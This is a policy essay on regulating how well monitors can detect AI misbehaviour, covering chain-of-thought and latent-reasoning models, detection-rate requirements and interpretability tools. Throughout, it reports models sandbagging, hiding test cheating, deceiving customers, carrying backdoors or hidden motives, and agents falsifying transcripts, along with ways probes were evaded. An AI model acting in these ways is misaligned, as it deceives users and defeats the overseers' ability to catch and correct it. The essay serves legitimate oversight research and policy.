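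Access to raw reasoning scored highest, with 22 points out of 25. Davies and Bearman kept uplift, which scored only 16, over some higher-scoring candidates because they wanted at least one indicator for every condition. They also added architecture, with 17 points, because a looped model can produce a CoT without depending on it for all of its complex reasoning. They based the scores largely on their judgement and call the exact rankings indicative.

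One rejected candidate was whether a developer has a tool for translating latent reasoning. It scored 13, partly because no validated translator exists. For a model that reasoned entirely in vectors, this candidate might be more informative than most of the five selected candidates.

Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered disclosures up to mid-October 2026. It rated all three as disclosing uplift fully and the other four indicators partially. A partial rating often meant that a company had tested only one area or released summaries instead of raw data.

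The best basis for an outcome requirement is how well a monitor detects harmful behaviour. Davies and Bearman have chain-of-thought monitoring in mind, but an evaluator could calculate the share of harmful behaviour a monitor misses whatever evidence the monitor uses.

### A clause that accepts any evidence

A detection requirement might read:

> A developer may put a frontier model into use only if an independent evaluator finds that a monitor detects at least 80 per cent of runs containing each kind of misbehaviour on the regulator's list, and wrongly flags no more than 5 per cent of other runs. The monitor may use any evidence it will also have in ordinary use. The evaluator must repeat the test after any change that could reduce detection.

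The percentages are illustrative and follow METR's results for GPT-5. If METR's side tasks were the regulator's list, GPT-5 would narrowly pass with its full CoT but fail with its reasoning hidden. Its developer would have a strong incentive to keep the reasoning readable, even though the clause does not require it. The developer could also pass by building a better monitor of the model's actions. METR's averages include some weak monitors, so a developer that used a strong one would probably do better.

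For a looped model that keeps its CoT, the evaluator would run the same test and would not need to count the loops. Suppose a monitor catches 70 per cent of the misbehaviour from the model's actions alone and 85 per cent when it also reads the CoT, so the model passes. The developer then doubles the number of loops, the CoT becomes less informative, and the combined rate falls to 76 per cent. If the model now fails, the developer would have to reduce the loops, make the CoT more informative, or find other evidence. The clause would apply in the same way if ordinary training had caused the fall, a case that a ban on looping would not cover.

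Other evidence would be hard to find at present. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds no promising backup plan at OpenAI in case CoT monitoring fails, though the company is investing in other methods.

The clause would be demanding because it covers "each kind of misbehaviour". Based on OpenAI's results, Astra might pass the test for sabotage but fail the one for sandbagging, and other frontier models might fail too.

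The regulator would then have to keep those models off the market or remove sandbagging from the list. Removing it would be awkward, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests can distort the tests regulators rely on. A reasonable first version of the law would set pass marks for detecting misbehaviour that leaves traces in a model's actions, and only require developers to report sandbagging results until better monitors exist.

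### The missing benchmark and the arbitrary pass mark

OpenAI released most of its test data so that other developers could report comparable results. But the critique found that the same test can use different questions for different models, because a problem qualifies only if the model reacts to the hint. For one DeepSeek model, 15 of 90 competition mathematics problems qualified every time and 60 never did. Another model would have a different set of qualifying problems, so the two scores would not be directly comparable.

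Outcome-property tests avoid this problem but depend on correct labels. One of OpenAI's tests uses programming tasks that are supposed to be impossible without cheating, so it labels every model that passes as cheating. The critics found a task that required a solution of at most 96 characters, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid one with 93. When the critics changed which solutions counted as cheating, some monitorability scores rose by about 17 percentage points.

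A regulator could fix much of this by commissioning a common set of tests and paying people to check the labels. It could also instruct every model to carry out the same tasks secretly, as METR does. But a model that has been told to misbehave may be easier or harder to catch than one that misbehaves on its own. The critics want researchers to build a shared collection of real incidents, but companies have commercial reasons to keep their own incidents private.

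The pass mark is harder to justify, because no research shows that catching 80 per cent of misbehaviour makes a model safe. Much depends on how many times the model must misbehave to cause the harm. If a plan needs five separate acts and a monitor has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each, the whole plan escapes notice with probability

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

If one act is enough, the probability is 20 per cent, so the regulator should set a higher pass mark for harms that take a single act. The first figure is also too optimistic for most real plans, because a monitor that misses one act will probably miss similar ones.

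A regulator could avoid choosing an absolute threshold by requiring each new model to be at least as easy to monitor as a reference model with readable reasoning. The reference model would have to stay the same. If each model only had to achieve 95 per cent of its predecessor's detection rate, the fifth successor could have a rate 23 per cent lower than the original's and still comply.

Any pass mark also needs a rule about sampling error. A monitor that catches 160 of 200 misbehaving runs has a measured rate of 80 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from 74 to 86 per cent. With the same measured rate over 2,000 runs, the range narrows to about 78 to 82 per cent. The law should specify whether the measured rate or the bottom of the range has to reach the pass mark. Using the bottom of the range protects the public better and gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests.

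### Training to pass the test

A developer that needs a certain score will be tempted to train for it, which may improve the score without making the model easier to monitor in practice. Korbak and colleagues warned that even grading only the outputs can affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that safe-looking reasoning can make a safe output more likely, so training that rewards safe outputs also reinforces that reasoning. The paper also introduced two changes to training that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with the usual method.

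Davies and Bearman try to limit gaming by specifying what information developers must report but not which test they must use. Developers can then adopt better tests, and if a company artificially improves one indicator, it may look inconsistent with the others. This works for a disclosure duty, but with a pass mark it would let each developer choose an easy test. The sample clause therefore needs the evaluator to choose the tests, keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

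Training can also make a model easier to monitor, which would give a developer whose model failed the test a legitimate way to improve it. The method that Bakker and Anwar tested in October 2026 has the model write several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an answer. It then rewards a chain according to how much it helps to predict its own answer:

reward = (1/L) × log(p / p̄)

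Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, p is the probability of the answer given its own chain, and p̄ is the answer's average probability across all chains in the group. Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and almost zero after the other three. The average is about 0.2, so p/p̄ is about 4 and the chain gets a positive reward. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the ratio would be 1 and the reward would be zero.

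The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

The gains varied across the three test models:

- A small programming model had learned to cheat on tests and hide it. A monitor that read only its CoT caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating before the new training and 37.4 per cent afterwards. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent.
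- A larger model had learned to deny product defects to customers. The monitor's catch rate for these denials rose from 39.5 to 93.1 per cent.
- Another version of the larger model had learned to write shorter reasoning. On science questions it regained about 56 per cent of the monitorability it had lost, and kept 80 per cent of the savings in tokens. On competition mathematics it regained only 24 per cent.

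Longer reasoning did not explain the result for the programming model. When the researchers rewarded another copy just for writing more, the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of its cheating.

The programming model also cheated in about 27 per cent of runs, down from 86 per cent. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 per cent of all runs to 17 per cent, mostly because the model cheated less. The model would still fail the sample clause, which measures only the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches.

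*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also reports general improvements from three other training methods, one of which rewards the model according to a monitor's judgement. But its two ways of scoring monitorability sometimes led to different conclusions on the same task, so a developer might pass or fail depending on which one the law adopted.

Bakker and Anwar say researchers still need to find out how well the gains persist after further training and under deliberate attempts at evasion. They also say their method becomes expensive for agents that work through many steps. A regulator could reasonably give a developer time to try such training after a failed test, but should not assume it will work.

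### Who runs the monitor and what they can see

A detection rate depends on the monitor as well as the model. METR found that more capable monitors caught more side tasks and that more capable agents completed more of them undetected. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways a monitor can fall short. It may not extract all the relevant information in the CoT, or it may misjudge that information. A model can therefore score poorly because the monitor is weak, even if its reasoning is informative.

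This objection to the sample clause is weaker than it first appears, because undetected sabotage does the same damage whichever part of the system failed, and a developer can pass the test by improving its monitor. But the evaluator has to test the monitor the developer will use. Davies and Bearman ask developers to disclose any important differences between the monitor tested and the one used.

If models are tested with different monitors, a developer could hide a decline in its model's monitorability by using a better monitor. The evaluator should therefore report a second figure, using the same monitor for every company's model. As models improve, the evaluator will have to replace that monitor and retest some older models with the new one to keep the figures comparable.

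The evaluator also needs access to the model's raw reasoning. Companies have reason to withhold it because of the risk of distillation and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. METR's study shows how conditions on access can limit an outside test. OpenAI provided the full reasoning of GPT-5 but asked METR to let only OpenAI models monitor it. METR also had to leave out tasks it wanted to keep secret, because the service that supplied the reasoning retained data.

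Some evaluators have had more access since then. In a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities that the company's own tests might have missed.

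Outsiders have also checked claims about training. OpenAI found it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, and concluded that this had probably not affected their monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The review is useful, but it assesses OpenAI's own investigation.

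These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators raw reasoning where proportionate, while Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including CoT monitorability, and finds that their readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates.

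A law based on the sample clause should therefore give the evaluator a right to see the raw reasoning and any other evidence the monitor uses, and to run its own monitors and secret tests on it. The evaluation should take place on the developer's premises, for the security reasons that CALEA illustrates. If the evidence is text, the evaluator can read a sample and judge whether the monitor's alarms are justified. If the evidence is a translation of the model's internal vectors, the evaluator must first establish that the translation is accurate.

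## Whether a model that reasons in latents could meet the requirement

The detection rate for a latent reasoning model depends on how well a tool can read its vectors. The case for naming natural language in a law rests on the assumption that no tool can read them well enough. Experiments on small models suggest that overseers can detect some behaviour about as well from vectors as from text, but the same tools can fail when the task changes.

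### The same behaviour with and without text

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of one model with about 1 billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, called CODI and SIM-CoT, used six continuous thoughts, which are vectors, instead of text. SIM-CoT's training included a decoder, a second model that learns to turn each vector back into the written step it replaced.

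As in OpenAI's intervention evaluations, the monitor had to detect when the model relied on a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. The researchers counted the model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the one suggested. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. The hints were correct, because a wrong answer that matched the hint would reveal the reliance.

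The original models did not all use hints. CODI's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 55.5 to 30.7 per cent when it received one. The researchers therefore trained every version to exploit hints and saved copies during training, so that they could compare monitors on models that relied on hints at different rates. By the end of training, CODI got 54.4 per cent right without a hint and 94.5 per cent with one. The version with written reasoning got 59.5 and 98.6 per cent.

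Some monitors read text. For the latent models, that text came from SIM-CoT's decoder or from the logit lens, which applies the model's own table of word scores to a vector and lists the highest-scoring words. Another monitor was a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise a behaviour in the model's activations (its internal numbers). This probe gave each token position i a value vᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and calculated

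layer score = Σ wᵢvᵢ

before combining the scores from several layers.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random run in which the model relied on a hint as more suspicious than a random run in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. "Familiar" questions resemble those used to train the monitor, and "new" ones come from another collection. The familiar scores are calculated from the published scores on new questions and the reported changes, so rounding may affect the last digit.

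| Model and monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, trained text monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, logit lens and text monitor | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, logit lens and text monitor | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
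| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The latent models were almost as easy to monitor on familiar mathematics as the model that wrote out its reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability in their setup depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written.

The results are less reassuring for a regulator than that conclusion suggests. The probe scored about 0.91 on mathematics and 0.94 on common sense even for the version that did no intermediate reasoning. It used the activations at the answer, where the hint's influence was apparently still visible. Detecting that influence is much easier than following a long plan before the model acts on it.

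The probe also worked poorly for SIM-CoT on new common-sense questions, where its score of 0.53 was little better than guessing. A developer that tested its probe only on familiar questions would have reported 0.78.

Written reasoning could also be monitored without labelled examples of the behaviour, which the probes and the monitors of translated vectors all needed. An ordinary language model with no special training read the reasoning and scored 0.88 on familiar mathematics and 0.87 on new problems. An overseer reading text may notice misconduct that nobody thought to label.

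An AUROC of 0.90 may also be too low for the sample outcome clause, which requires the monitor to catch 80 per cent of the behaviour. If the monitor's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 57 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to catch 80 per cent at that rate. None of the monitors averaged 0.96 on any version of the model, including the one that wrote out its reasoning.

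### Decoding a continuous thought

Decoders are more promising than probes because they could show an overseer what the model worked out, while a probe shows only whether one known behaviour is present. So far they do this best for arithmetic. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) took a model that reasons in repeated latent steps and decoded the five most likely tokens after each step. The correct digit usually appeared midway and then rose to first place when the model was right, but the candidates kept changing when it was wrong.

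Training a model with a decoder does not guarantee a useful translation of its latent reasoning. On common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder collapsed into repeating a stock phrase about "People", whatever the model was doing, and on mathematics it gave the monitor no advantage over the logit lens.

Newer designs do better. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model whose decoded thoughts contained every expected intermediate result, in the right order, on about half of the questions, more than for any competing latent model. When the researchers edited questions to change an intermediate result, the decoded thoughts usually showed the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the competing models. This is better evidence than a plausible translation alone, but an investigator would still lack a complete record for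 the other half of the questions.

A powerful decoder can also produce convincing steps by solving the problem itself. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) guards against this by giving the decoder only the latent thoughts, not the question. Any regulator that accepted decoded reasoning as evidence should require the same precaution.

A decoder can follow the logic and still get the facts wrong. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes one that sometimes replaced "Eliza" with "Ethan" or metres with miles. The paper considers these errors inconsequential, which they are in a school mathematics problem, but similar errors would matter to an investigator who needs to know which company's server an agent planned to attack.

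Researchers disagree about how much such evidence explains. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses three kinds of probe to argue that continuous thoughts contain meaningful reasoning steps that people can steer. By contrast, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a causal study of Coconut and CODI, urges caution in its title.

Ferreira and colleagues describe the work closest to the safety question, an experiment by Ramjee. Ramjee trained a Coconut-style model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and a probe detected misaligned reasoning in the model's continuous thoughts even when its output looked harmless. The experiment shows that misconduct can leave a detectable trace in vectors, but not that a probe would recognise misconduct its trainers had not planted.

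### Translating the activations of frontier models

Anthropic has translated activations from much larger models, though these models still write out their reasoning. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a model turns an activation into a short text and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. The researchers measure success as

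variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

and their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text failed to capture a fifth or more of the variation.

The method needs no labelled examples of misconduct. The researchers edited the explanations to test whether they reflected something the model used. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, which is evidence of a causal but unreliable link.

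For an auditing exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI investigators with the translations found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for investigators with other tools. Most attempts therefore failed even with the translations.

The translations often invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than specific claims, and give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens. They can catch many invented details by checking them against the text the model was reading or writing, but a long run of continuous thoughts would provide no such text.

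The amount of computation is another obstacle, since the system generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, translating every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. Translating 50 positions would take only 15,000, but a sample can miss the important moment. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, translations of 50 sampled positions showed that the model suspected a test less often than its own writing did.

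Tools that need less compute reveal less but can run more widely. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a lens that lists concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never reach its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version of the lens finds intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that its probes can detect cheating on training tasks in real time.

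In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that would produce results sooner. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It considers the work urgent because it expects models to reason more without writing it down. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

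### What readable reasoning leaves out

A rule that protects text would not ensure that the text is complete. When the model with written reasoning relied on a hint in a common-sense question, its reasoning omitted the chosen answer only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when it had not relied on the hint. It usually wrote something that could plausibly support the hinted answer. This was harder in mathematics, where the last calculation contradicted the answer in 79 per cent of runs that relied on a hint and in 4 per cent of the others.

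This explains why the text monitor scored 0.68 on common sense while the probe scored 0.81 on the same model. Ferreira and colleagues tested the explanation by taking runs that relied on the hint and replacing their reasoning with reasoning from unrelated questions. This made the mismatch obvious, and the text monitor's score rose to 0.82.

Larger models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, Anthropic translated the model's activations and in 16 per cent of cases found signs that it suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular programming benchmark and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, but the signs became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic, as they should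 if the measurement is sound.

Text can also be tampered with after a model has written it. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts that METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

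*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that researchers should treat reasoning as happening mainly in hidden states, and the written chain as an often imperfect report of it. If that is right, a natural-language mandate protects only the report. Overseers would still find the report useful, but they would also need to probe hidden states, even in models that comply fully with the mandate.

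### From a billion parameters to the frontier

The experiments do not show that anyone can read the reasoning of a frontier model that plans for hours in continuous thoughts, which is the case where a regulator most needs evidence. The latent reasoning models in the monitoring experiments are small and solve short problems, and the frontier models whose activations Anthropic translates still reason largely in text.

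Several limitations suggest that these small-scale results will transfer poorly. Six vectors replaced about three written steps in the mathematics problems, whereas an agent may take thousands of steps. Ferreira and colleagues did not test looped models, and they induced the behaviour they wanted to detect. They also leave open whether the signal would survive reinforcement learning. According to Henry, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

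Translations might be more informative for larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained three systems, and the one for their largest model did best on four of five tests of whether the translations were informative. But the systems also differed in their training, and the researchers warn against reading the result as a comparison of model sizes.

Present evidence supports a temporary preference for text better than it supports a permanent rule. On that evidence, a legislature would be wrong to declare vectors unreadable in principle, or to accept a frontier latent model because a probe worked on a small one.

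### Who should have to prove it

Under an outcome requirement, the developer should have to prove that its latent model is monitorable, because it chose the architecture and holds the weights needed to train probes and decoders. Outsiders cannot examine a closed model's activations. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading that instead, but calls this a proxy, and it would reveal little about what the closed model was planning. If the regulator had to prove that a model was unreadable, it would have to show that no possible tool could work, and any uncertainty would count in favour of release.

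The objection is that a developer may face a demand for proof that nobody knows how to satisfy, while a rival with fluent but unfaithful text gets the benefit of the doubt. The answer is to put both models through the same detection test and say in advance what extra evidence a translation needs. The studies suggest four checks:

- The monitor works on kinds of task that its training did not include. SIM-CoT's probe would have failed this check.
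- It does at least as well as a monitor reading a comparable model with written reasoning. At frontier scale a second model would be expensive, so a regulator might accept smaller matched pairs together with tests of the full model.
- Changing the translated content changes the model's behaviour as predicted, as the edited rhyme did about half the time.
- The monitor still works after evaluators try to train the model to evade it. Bailey and colleagues, whose work Henry cites, reduced one probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over training.

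None of the latent models in these studies has passed all four. A developer could reasonably ask for a lower standard where a missed act would do little harm, and the regulator could allow latent reasoning there first.

A disclosure duty could help produce the missing evidence sooner. Developers would report how much of their monitoring depends on text, how well that monitoring performs on new tasks, and how often internal tools find something the text omits. They could also keep the continuous thoughts from risky work. Henry points out that nobody can store everything a model computes, but these vectors are a small part of it. If each has 8,000 numbers of 16 bits, 10,000 of them take 160 megabytes. Storing that much is affordable for selected work, and investigators with access to the weights could later apply better decoders to the vectors.

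### Research under a language rule

A rule requiring natural language would discourage some of this research more than the rest. Anthropic and Goodfire already build tools to examine the activations of models that write, because the text doesn't show everything the models are doing. They would have the same reason to continue under a mandate, and some of what they learned might apply to models that reason in latents.

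Work on making latent models themselves easier to monitor would suffer more. Ferreira and colleagues propose reserving some of a model's latent steps for information that a monitor needs, or combining latent and written reasoning in one model. University researchers could try both on models small enough to fall below a frontier law's threshold. Only a large developer could test whether the designs work at scale, and it would have little reason to pay for the experiment if it could never sell the result. A legislature that specifies natural language should therefore license supervised research on larger latent models and require the regulator to judge any that pass the four checks.
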